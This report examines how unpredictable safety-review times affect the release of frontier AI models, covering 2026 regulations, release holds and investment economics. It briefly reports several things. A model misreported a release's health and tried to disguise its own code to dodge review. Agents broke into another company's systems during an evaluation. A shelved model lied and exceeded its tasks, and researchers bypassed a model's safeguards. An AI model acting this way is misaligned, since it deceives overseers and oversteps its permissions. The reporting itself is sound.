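# Uncertain Safety Review Times and the Release of Frontier AI Models

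## How frontier models are reviewed for safety before release

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time it is made. Developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI test these models for dangers before releasing them to the public. They check, for example, whether a model could help someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon, and whether it acts against its instructions. Outside evaluators often take part, and government bodies now do too. The safety review consists of this testing and the judgement made at the end of it.

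The review duration runs from the day a developer submits a model until the day it can release the model without further holds. Developers often cannot predict it, because testers may find a fault that takes a week to repair or one that takes months, and few rules set a deadline for reviewers. A company might respond by saving up several advances for one large release, keeping a model for its own staff, or submitting when and where it expects the fewest questions. Any of these could leave the public less safe than a predictable wait would. How likely companies are to do so depends on who can hold up a release, at what stage and for how long.

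### From the end of training to general availability

Anthropic's release of 9 June 2026 shows the review process in some detail, because the company published a system card (an account of a model's tests) of more than 300 pages. The *System Card* (2026) covers one model released under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners, while Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights but extra safeguards, went on general release.

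Anthropic saved snapshots of the model at various points during training. Unless the card notes otherwise, its results come from the final snapshots, so most of the published testing had to wait until training was finished or nearly finished. This can delay a review early on, because a developer that retrains a model late to fix a fault has to work out which earlier results still hold.

Anthropic's staff also used the model before release. One product engineer used it to add a setting to two coding tools, and others had it translate prompts for safety tests. Such pilot use also provides evidence of how the model behaves. The card lists cases in which the model reported a production release as healthy without enough checking, and one in which it tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. A developer can stop internal use when it sees such behavior, but in the United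 States, Britain and the EU it doesn't need a reviewer's permission to start.

The developer then formally tests the model against its safety framework, a written policy that sets the safeguards required at each level of dangerous capability. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company put the risk of the model itself acting harmfully at "very low" and found it well below human engineers at automating AI research. The result on weapons was closer. Anthropic treated the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not as having crossed the higher threshold for novel ones, and admitted that this was "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. A close call can easily lengthen a review, since the developer can order more tests, or assume the worst and build stronger safeguards before continuing.

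Outside evaluators also tested the same model. METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested it on AI research. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested its hacking ability, tried to break its safeguards and examined its behaviour. Anthropic also ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. None of these testers could forbid the release, but a serious finding from any of them would have given the company something to fix and retest.

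The last decision before general availability is whether to extend a model beyond a limited release to selected outside customers or partners. Anthropic kept its earlier Mythos model at the limited stage. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* reported in May 2026 that the company declined to release that model publicly because of its skill at finding security flaws in software. In June, Anthropic released a Mythos-level model, Fable 5, for general use after adding safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes how Fable 5 hands certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative at launch, and that the weaker model would also end up handling some legitimate scientific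 and security work. A developer can therefore release a model earlier by restricting it more. Within two days of launch, Anthropic had changed how one of the new safeguards behaved and revised the model's card to match.

### Who reviews, and with what power

The developer is the only party involved at every stage and the only one that can stop a release at any of them. Other parties have narrower powers, and several have only those the developer grants. An evaluator such as METR depends on the developer for access. It can report an unfavorable result, which may well affect the developer's reputation, but it cannot order a delay.

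The main American testing body is CAISI, a centre within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It replaced the Biden-era US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute and tests models under agreements with developers. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* dates the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to August 2024; the centre has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can see what the model can do when nothing blocks it, and the agreements allow testing in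 classified settings. NIST described the resulting product improvements as voluntary, and announced no time limit for an evaluation and no power to block a release.

CAISI's position has since become less settled. Its name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that in October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A month later, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story, described a request that the centre's officials report informally to a White House office. AP reporting in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) added that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Developers therefore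 have little besides their own past dealings with the centre to help them estimate how long a CAISI evaluation will take.

Britain's AISI has a strong technical reputation but cannot compel developers to submit their models for testing. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at multiple stages of development. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that a year later the company declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, and that people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times the decision had caused concern in Whitehall. The release did not depend on AISI's access, and neither side has disclosed whether AISI will get the model later.

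Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to demand information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* puts the maximum fine at 3% of global annual turnover. The Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and keeps its formal powers for cases these do not resolve. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a similar step in the formal procedure, in which the Office may open a structured dialogue before demanding measures, and the Commission can then make any commitments the developer offers binding. Developers do not have to wait for a permit from the Office before releasing a model.

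### Executive Order 14409 and its 30 days

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good a model is at cyber operations and a voluntary framework for developers. The agencies have not published the framework. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". This process is separate from the CAISI agreements, and the Commerce Department has only a consulting role in it.

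The White House's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, allows a developer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". Many accounts misreport this as 30 days before public release. Lawyers also blur the distinction. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, mentions the trusted partners in its summary but later refers to access before the developer releases a model "more broadly".

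The difference can amount to weeks or months. Suppose a developer hands over a covered model on 1 March and the government uses the full 30 days. The model reaches trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together, on 31 March. General availability comes after a partner phase for which the order sets no maximum length. The order also sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, so the period before the handover is open-ended too. The 30-day limit applies only to the government's access in the middle of the process. The government has no duty to reach a conclusion by day 30, and its silence on that day does not count as clearance.

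The number of days changed after a late dispute. Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May that allowed up to 90 days, but he rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after objections from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, found only one other notable change in the signed version, which added the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials whom the agencies consult. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR, called the result a minor win for the tech industry but thought the old fear remained that a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

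Review is voluntary for now. By its own terms, the order does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. It also creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer whose answer comes late cannot sue for a faster one. The law firm Wilson Sonsini said the lack of response times makes development planning uncertain. It also noted that developers will see assessment results only "as appropriate" and will have little scope to challenge a designation. In its view, a covered model would be a strong candidate for export controls, which gives developers another reason to hesitate before requesting an assessment. Developers face no penalty for staying out, but Levi and colleagues warn that those who do may be at a disadvantage when the government awards contracts and trusted partners are chosen.

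### What the EU code and California's law require

The EU's timing rules are in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily sign as a way of meeting their duties under the AI Act. The relevant part applies to the most advanced models, which the Act presumes to include any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Under the text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory must confirm its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. For an established developer with a framework already in force, this requirement probably adds little delay.

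The heavier duty is to complete a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market. If the developer finds the risk unacceptable, it must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess the risk again. It can proceed only once the risk is acceptable, and the code doesn't limit how many times these steps may be repeated. If a later change to the model undermines the original safety case, the developer must complete another assessment before putting the changed model on the market. This matters to any company deciding between many small updates and one big one.

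A developer must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report, containing its test results and its reasons for releasing the model, by the day the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days (three weeks) later, as long as it provides an interim version with the main justification without delay. A developer can therefore release a model in Europe before the Office has finished reading the report, but the Office may object later.

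California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) does not require developers to wait before releasing a model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the full text. A frontier developer, meaning one that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report.

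When the report is due depends on the definition of "deploy", which means making a model available to a third party for use, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Sending a model to METR or CAISI for testing therefore does not trigger the report. On a plain reading, giving it to a partner company for that company's own work does, so the report is due at limited release rather than at general availability.

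Large developers face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for breaking their own published framework or failing to publish a report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check it. New York and Illinois have similar legal frameworks. The fine is small for a company of this size, and the duty to follow its own framework probably does more to hold back a release.

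| Regime | Trigger | Time limit | Consequence of missing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14409: coverage decision | Developer asks whether a model is covered | None | None |
| Order 14409: government access | Planned release of a covered model to trusted partners | Up to 30 days of access beforehand | None in the order |
| CAISI agreements | Developer supplies a model | None announced | None announced |
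| UK AISI testing | Developer agrees to a test | None in law | None; testing is voluntary |
| EU code: safety framework | Notice to the Commission; market release | Within 4 weeks of notice and at least 2 weeks before release | Dialogue with the AI Office, then its formal powers under the AI Act |
| EU code: risk assessment | Market release, or a material change to the model | Complete before release | As above; no release while risk is unacceptable |
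| EU code: Model Report | Market release | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Dialogue, then formal powers |
| California SB 53 | Deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Before or at deployment | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |

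## What is uncertain about the timing of a review

Timing uncertainty is the range of review durations a developer considers possible before submitting a model, and how likely each one is. Even a long review can be free of it. If every frontier model spent exactly 90 days with testers, a developer could submit each one 90 days before its planned launch and arrange staff, computing capacity and customers around that date. The wait would be costly, but the developer would know the cost in advance. If one review always takes 60 days and another is equally likely to take 30 or 90, both average 60 days, but only a developer facing the first can name a launch date when it submits. A reviewer can therefore reduce timing uncertainty without getting any faster on average.

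A developer that calls a review unpredictable may mean any of five things. It may not know whether the rules cover its model, when the review period starts, how long testing will take, what the decision will be, or whether someone can stop the model after release. A promise that settles one of these questions may leave the others uncertain.

### Five things a developer may not know

Not knowing whether the rules cover a model can make its delay uncertain even when the review has a fixed length. Suppose that covered models wait exactly 30 days, other models don't wait at all, and a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its model is covered. The average delay is 15 days, but the actual delay will be either zero or 30, so the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is also 15 days. In general, with a chance p of coverage and a fixed review of D days, the average is pD and the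 standard deviation is D√(p(1 − p)). The standard deviation falls to zero once the developer knows whether its model is covered. A developer that is sure of coverage therefore faces a longer average delay than one that is unsure, but no uncertainty from this source.

A time limit is also of little use to a developer that doesn't know when the count begins. It might begin when officials first see the model, receive a working version, or accept the paperwork as complete. A reviewer that takes five weeks to accept the paperwork and then finishes in 30 days has met a 30-day limit, although the developer has waited 65 days. If acceptance always took five weeks, the developer could plan for it by submitting everything five weeks earlier.

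The length of testing varies because testers follow up what they find. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open model in years to run more safety tests. It had expected to release the model the following week. AI News quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying, "We are not yet sure how long it will take us."

The verdict can change a release date even when each round of testing has a fixed length. Suppose a round of testing and repair takes exactly 14 days and a model has a one-in-three chance of failing each round. The average review takes 21 days, with a standard deviation of about 12 days. A third of models need a second round, and one in nine needs a third. In practice, some models never pass. Reviewers can't remove this uncertainty entirely, and they shouldn't want to, because developers would learn nothing from a review whose verdict they could always predict.

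Lastly, a government may stop a model after its release. This probably does more damage than an equally long delay before launch, because customers have begun to depend on the model. A longer review helps prevent such a stop only if the extra time exposes the fault that would otherwise cause it.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: stopped after release

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AISI, private testers and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours in the preceding weeks trying to break Fable's safeguards. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, the company received an export-control directive barring access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could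 not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, found that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The two sides had no agreed test for deciding whether such a bypass justified a recall, and Anthropic complained that governments lack a standard for when to act.

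On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to some US organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put their number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests. Anthropic said the classifier stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding work more often. CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards.

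Of the five kinds of uncertainty, this case mainly shows the risk of a later stop. The review ended on 9 June if measured to the launch, but on 1 July if measured to the day Anthropic could offer Fable 5 without further holds. On launch day, the company had little reason to expect the two dates to differ. It may have had some warning before the letter came, since Bove, citing Politico, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Once the order was in force, Anthropic also didn't know how long it would have to wait or what standard it would have to meet to get the models back. In its statement that Friday, the company called the order a misunderstanding and gave no date for restoring access.

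How much other developers should worry depends on why the government acted. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that some observers saw the order as further punishment of a company already in a legal fight with the Pentagon. Others thought Anthropic had provoked it by advertising how dangerous its models were. Under either explanation, the risk of a stop differs from company to company, so Anthropic's experience is not a good estimate of a rival's risk.

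### GPT-5.6: held with no fixed end

On 24 June, before the launch of OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-5.6, Altman discussed it with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release it first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

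OpenAI agreed, and began the limited preview on 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said general availability would follow "in the coming weeks" and that such a process should not become the long-term default. Altman had told employees he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks after the preview. The company announced the release date late on 7 July and released the model to the public on 9 July.

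Much of the uncertainty was about how to count the length of the review. OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the 12 June order against Anthropic, so the government's involvement lasted more than 27 days. The hold lasted 13 days, counted from the start of the preview. No rule established which count was right or when either had to stop. The 30-day limit in Executive Order 14409 didn't settle this, because the framework did not yet exist and the limit doesn't cover the partner phase, which GPT-5.6 was in throughout the hold.

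It was also unclear whether OpenAI needed the government's approval. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* reported, from a source familiar with the situation, that the company received approval after testing by CAISI and meetings with officials. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. If so, OpenAI could have launched at any time, but it had just seen a competitor lose two models on a Friday evening, which must have made waiting look sensible. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, has called the arrangement an informal licensing regime, and other critics object that companies have no published criteria to meet and no means of appeal.

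The government's request may not account for all 13 days. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI planned two more weeks of attacks by human testers before the full launch, so the public might have got GPT-5.6 at about the same time without the request.

### The framework that stayed private

An official told Semafor that the White House had finished its review framework in time for the 1 August deadline. On 4 August, officials went through the framework in Washington with Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and some smaller companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration had no plans to publish it. It was still unpublished when CBS News covered the subject again on 10 September.

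The uncertainty is mostly about which models the framework covers. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cites people briefed on the framework, who said that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that nothing clearly defines "state of the art". The exact threshold is secret. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that companies wanted to learn early whether models still in development would be covered. At that stage, a developer can still change its plans easily.

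Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that five weeks after the briefing, sources still didn't know how to engage the government, who would review the models or how to define a covered model. Developers can hardly estimate when a review will end if they don't know how to start one.

Some companies face more of this uncertainty than others. Those at the briefing had at least seen a draft, and Semafor expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way, which would give companies with experience of CAISI's tests a rough guide. A company that officials had not briefed would have to decide whether to opt in without knowing the terms. The framework does not cover open models, so their developers do not face this uncertainty.

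Companies also can't be sure that the rule will last, a problem economists call policy uncertainty. The draft that Trump abandoned in May allowed three times as many days as the order he signed, and its testing would have been mandatory, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. A company planning a release for the following spring had to consider that the rule might change again.

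### Astra: the developer's own review

A company's own safety review can be open-ended, as a government's can. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was expanding its tests and pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

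OpenAI had already paused one form of training, reinforcement learning, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, after its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company's largest planned training run remained on hold until it had more evidence that its models behave as intended, but gave no date for starting the run. OpenAI restarted a large run ten days later.

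By 1 September the company had concluded that Astra did reach the critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company nevertheless judged the safeguards good enough for release, after several weeks of delay to strengthen and test them. A verdict therefore depends on both how dangerous the model is and how well the safeguards work, and a developer may be able to predict one without the other. On 3 September OpenAI released the model, now named GPT-6 Astra, to a limited set of organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers would get it within days.

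OpenAI had planned to release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters wire report, said researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It also went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, noted that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help.

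The case of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that even a developer can be uncertain about the verdict of a safety review. OpenAI knew its own tests, standards and models better than any outsider could, but it still had to cancel the model's release, which it had planned for the following month. Four weeks earlier, it had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best kept to its instructions and limits. A government deadline would have made no difference, because no government was holding GPT-6.1 Astra back.

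### Why the cases say little about typical durations

| Case | From | To | Days | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 withdrawal | 12 June: order | 1 July: access restored | 19 | Stop after release |
| GPT-5.6 hold | 26 June: limited preview | 9 July: public launch | 13 | Clock and verdict |
| GPT-6 Astra slowdown | 7 August: announcement | 3 September: first customers | 27 | Length of testing and verdict |
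| GPT-6.1 Astra | Not public | Shelved by 28 September | No release | Verdict |

The three completed durations in the table are too few to show that reviews take two to four weeks. Even if all three came from one stable process, the next case would have a one-in-four chance of outlasting them, since each of the four would be equally likely to be the longest. They also came from different processes. Anthropic was repairing a released model under a legal order, while OpenAI was responding to a request in one case and following its own policy in the other.

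The selection of cases also makes review times uncertain, because journalists write about models that have been delayed. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and Google said in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. If most of these passed without delay, the well-known cases make reviews look slower and more erratic than they are. Averaging only finished reviews can make reviews look faster than they are, because it leaves out GPT-6.1 Astra, which has no completed duration, and any model that a developer quietly dropped.

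Timing uncertainty depends on what developers expected beforehand, so even a full list of review durations would not measure it. Reviews could range from one week to ten and still be predictable if everyone knew that models with strong hacking skills take longer. Someone would have to record developers' forecasts at submission and compare them with the outcomes. The 2026 cases allow one rough comparison, in which Altman hoped for a couple of weeks and the review of GPT-5.6 took 13 days. His forecast was good, although the government had not committed to that timing.

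### The argument in five premises

Some of this uncertainty comes from reviewers and their rules, and a government could reduce that part by promising developers a more predictable timetable. The argument that this would make frontier AI safer has five premises, any of which could be false.

1. Developers cannot predict review durations well. The cases of 2026 make this plausible, especially for a stop after release, but they do not show how large the errors usually are.
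2. Unpredictability costs developers something in itself, apart from the average wait. If a developer would give up nothing to exchange an even chance of 30 or 90 days for a certain 60, a guarantee has no such cost to remove.
3. Evading the review or rearranging releases around it is cheaper than bearing that cost. A developer might combine several advances in one release, use a model only inside the company, or choose when and where to submit. Each of these has costs of its own, such as lost sales.
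4. Those responses raise risk. A developer that holds a model back might use the time to test it more thoroughly, in which case the public could end up safer.
5. A guarantee can reduce the unpredictability without reducing scrutiny, meaning the chance that a review finds a serious fault before release, given that there is one. If reviewers met their deadlines by skipping tests, developers would get their launch dates and the public would get a weaker review.

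## When uncertainty makes it worth waiting

Economists' standard explanation of why uncertainty makes companies hold back starts from the real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to make a costly and hard-to-reverse decision later, when the holder knows more. A developer with a finished model that it could launch this month or next has such an option, as does a company that owns a site where it could build a factory. Launching or building uses up the option, because the company can no longer decide against it if bad news arrives.

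The usual rule is to invest whenever the expected return, discounted to today's money, exceeds the cost. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explained why this rule fails when a company can't recover its money but could invest later instead. Suppose a factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year. Widgets sell for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At 10% interest, building now has an expected net value of $300, so the company should build under the usual rule. But waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an expected net value of $386. The company loses a year's sales but avoids owning the factory if the price falls to $50. If the factory cost less than $642, the lost sales would outweigh that benefit and the company should build at once.

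### A launch with $100 million at stake

The same reasoning applies to a model launch. In this invented example, launch preparations such as marketing and reserved computing capacity cost $100 million, which the developer cannot recover. The launch is worth $180 million if reviews turn out short and $60 million if they turn out long. The two outcomes are equally likely, and in a month the developer will know which it is.

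The launch is worth $120 million on average, so committing now is worth $20 million. A developer that waits will spend the money only if reviews turn out short, and there is a one-in-two chance of that. The month's delay would then reduce its net gain by a tenth, from $80 million to $72 million. Waiting is therefore worth $36 million.

Waiting is worth $16 million more than committing now because it avoids a 50% chance of losing $40 million, an expected loss of $20 million, and gives up $4 million through the delay. The two options would be equally good if the month's delay cost half of the net gain rather than a tenth, which could happen if a rival were about to launch something better.

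If the reviewer made every review the same medium length, the launch would be worth $120 million for certain. The developer would then commit at once, since waiting would reduce its $20 million gain to $18 million. But the developer would be worse off than before, when it had an option worth $36 million. If the reviewer instead told the developer today whether reviews would be short or long, the option would be worth $40 million. Uncertainty can therefore delay a launch at no net cost to the developer, which weakens the premise that unpredictability is a cost in itself. The example leaves out the direct costs of a random delay, such as idle staff.

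### Why bad news counts for more than good

Bernanke (1983), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, treated the timing of an investment as a trade-off between the extra returns from committing early and the information a company gains by waiting. From this he derived the bad news principle, which holds that a company's choice between investing now and waiting depends on how likely the bad outcomes are and how bad they would be. The size of the good outcomes hardly matters, because the company would invest in those cases anyway.

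Changing one figure at a time in the launch example shows the effect.

| Worth if reviews are short | Worth if reviews are long | Commit now | Wait a month | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $180m | $60m | $20m | $36m | $16m |
| $200m | $60m | $30m | $45m | $15m |
| $180m | $40m | $10m | $36m | $26m |
| $120m | $120m | $20m | $18m | −$2m |

Adding $20 million to the good outcome reduces the advantage of waiting by only $1 million, because the delay costs slightly more, while taking $20 million from the bad outcome raises it by $10 million. If developers are holding back for this reason, cutting the quickest reviews from 20 days to 10 will do little to change their decision. Shortening the slowest reviews, or making them rarer, should do much more.

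Bernanke used the theory to explain why investment rises and falls across an economy. An event with unclear long-run implications temporarily makes waiting more valuable for many companies at once. The government's order against Anthropic on 12 June 2026 could have had this effect on other developers, since they would learn a good deal about how far the government meant to go by waiting a few weeks.

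### How large the premium on waiting can be

In the launch example, all the news arrives on one date. For many projects, the expected value drifts up and down continuously. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out the best policy for that case, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made it standard in their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company should commit once the project's value V reaches a certain multiple of its cost I:

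V = I × b/(b − 1)

The number b is always greater than 1. It gives the percentage by which the option to wait gains value when the project's value rises by 1%. It depends on the interest rate r, the volatility σ (the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in the project's value) and the payout rate δ, which is the share of the project's value that the company forgoes for each year it waits:

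b = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √[((r − δ)/σ² − 1/2)² + 2r/σ²]

With interest and payout rates both at 4%, this simplifies to b = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 0.08/σ²). At a volatility of 20%, b is 2, so the developer should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. McDonald and Siegel also found a multiple of two for figures they considered reasonable. At a volatility of 40%, b falls to about 1.37 and the multiple rises to about 3.7, so a launch that cost $100 million would have to be worth about $370 million before the developer went ahead.

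Multiples this high are unlikely for frontier models. A model probably loses value much faster than 4% a year, because rivals keep releasing better ones. With a payout rate of 50% a year and volatility still at 40%, the multiple is only about 1.2. The formula also assumes that the value moves gradually and that the opportunity never expires. A review verdict arrives all at once, so the one-month example is closer to a developer's actual position.

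### Learning by waiting and learning by submitting

So far, the news has arrived whether or not the company acts, as it does when prices or regulations change. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, distinguished this kind of uncertainty from technical uncertainty, which a company can resolve only by starting the project. For example, nobody knows how hard a new aircraft will be to develop until engineers try.

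The two kinds of uncertainty have opposite effects. Suppose a project pays $3.20 and costs $3 today, but next year the cost will be either $2 or $4, with equal chances. If the company starts now, it earns 20 cents. If it waits and starts only if the cost falls, it earns 60 cents on average, so it should wait.

Now suppose a project pays $2.80 and the company must spend $1 to begin. After that, the project is equally likely to be finished or to need another $4. The expected cost of finishing is $3, which is more than the project pays. But the company can give up if the project needs the extra $4, so on average it earns $1.40 (half of $2.80) minus the first $1, or 40 cents. It should start now, because it wouldn't learn anything by waiting.

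*R&D Uncertainty and Cycles* (Crouzet and Eberly, 2026) uses Pindyck's model to explain why American companies cut research spending much less in recessions than spending on equipment and buildings. Uncertainty tends to rise in a recession, which is a reason to postpone buying a machine but can be a reason to run an experiment. If all the uncertainty is technical and there is no discounting, a company should start a project as long as its expected cost is below (1 + σ²/2) times its payoff. At a volatility (σ) of 40%, the expected cost could be up to 8% above the payoff. Other economists explain the same pattern differently, for example by the cost of adjusting research budgets.

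A developer facing a safety review is uncertain about both what the rules will be and how long its own review will take. It may learn the rules by waiting, but it generally has to submit its model to find out how long the review will take.

| What the developer doesn't know | What it learns by waiting | What it learns by submitting |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the rules cover its model | The answer, if officials publish a definition | The answer, if officials decide its case |
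| When the review period starts | The answer, if officials publish one | The answer |
| How long testing will take | Little, except from rivals' reviews | The answer |
| What the verdict will be | Little, except from rivals' reviews | The answer |
| Whether a government will stop the model after release | Something, from the treatment of other models | Little |
| Whether the present rule will last | More as time passes | Nothing |

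The developer can therefore submit early and still delay the launch spending. Suppose the developer in the launch example has to submit, which costs $5 million, to find out whether its review will be short or long. If it submits today and holds back the $100 million until it finds out, its plan is worth $36 million minus $5 million, or $31 million. If it waits a month without submitting, it learns nothing and still has the whole review ahead of it.

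Saphores, Gravel and Bernard (2003), in *Environmental Impact Assessment and Investment under Uncertainty*, studied this two-step decision for a power line between Quebec and Ontario. The environmental review cost about C$2 million and took up to two years, while the line would cost C$185 million. They assumed a 50% chance of approval and treated the length of the review as known. In their model, greater uncertainty about the line's profits always made the utility demand higher expected profits before building. Its effect on when to apply for approval depended on how long the approval lasted. If approval never expired, greater uncertainty led the utility to apply sooner. If approval lasted seven years, moderate uncertainty delayed the application, and only high uncertainty brought it forward. The utility also waited longer to apply when approval expired sooner.

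AI developers may have a similar reason to submit late. A clearance is of little use to a developer that plans to retrain the model if retraining would require another review. Submitting can also have consequences that a developer can't undo, such as the export controls that Wilson Sonsini warned about. If a developer expects submission to bring new restrictions, the argument for waiting before a hard-to-reverse step applies to submitting too.

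### When the project takes a long time

In *Investment Lags* (1996), Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange found another exception to the usual effect by adding a delay between the decision to invest and the first revenue. A company that waits for good news before starting still has to build, and may miss the best of the market. If it starts now and the market collapses, it can abandon the project. More uncertainty then raises the possible gain while the possible loss stays limited, so it can lead companies to invest sooner.

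*Lags, Convexity and the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* reworks the model so that it has an exact solution, and finds that uncertainty still discourages investment when the delay is short. If the delay is long enough, rising uncertainty at first makes companies demand higher profits before they invest, but beyond some point it makes them accept lower ones.

Economists disagree about how much of this is due to the lag. Jeon (2024), in *Time-to-Build, Regulation, and Investment*, attributes the result to the assumption that the company can abandon the project. Saphores and colleagues attributed it to a related assumption about what happens when profits fall very low. They found that uncertainty delayed building their power line, as it ordinarily would, even though construction took two years. The evidence from industry is also mixed. Jeon cites a study of American copper mines by Vadim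 Marmer and Margaret Slade, who found in a simple statistical comparison that uncertainty encouraged investment. When they fitted Bar-Ilan and Strange's full model to the same industry, the relationship changed with the level of uncertainty.

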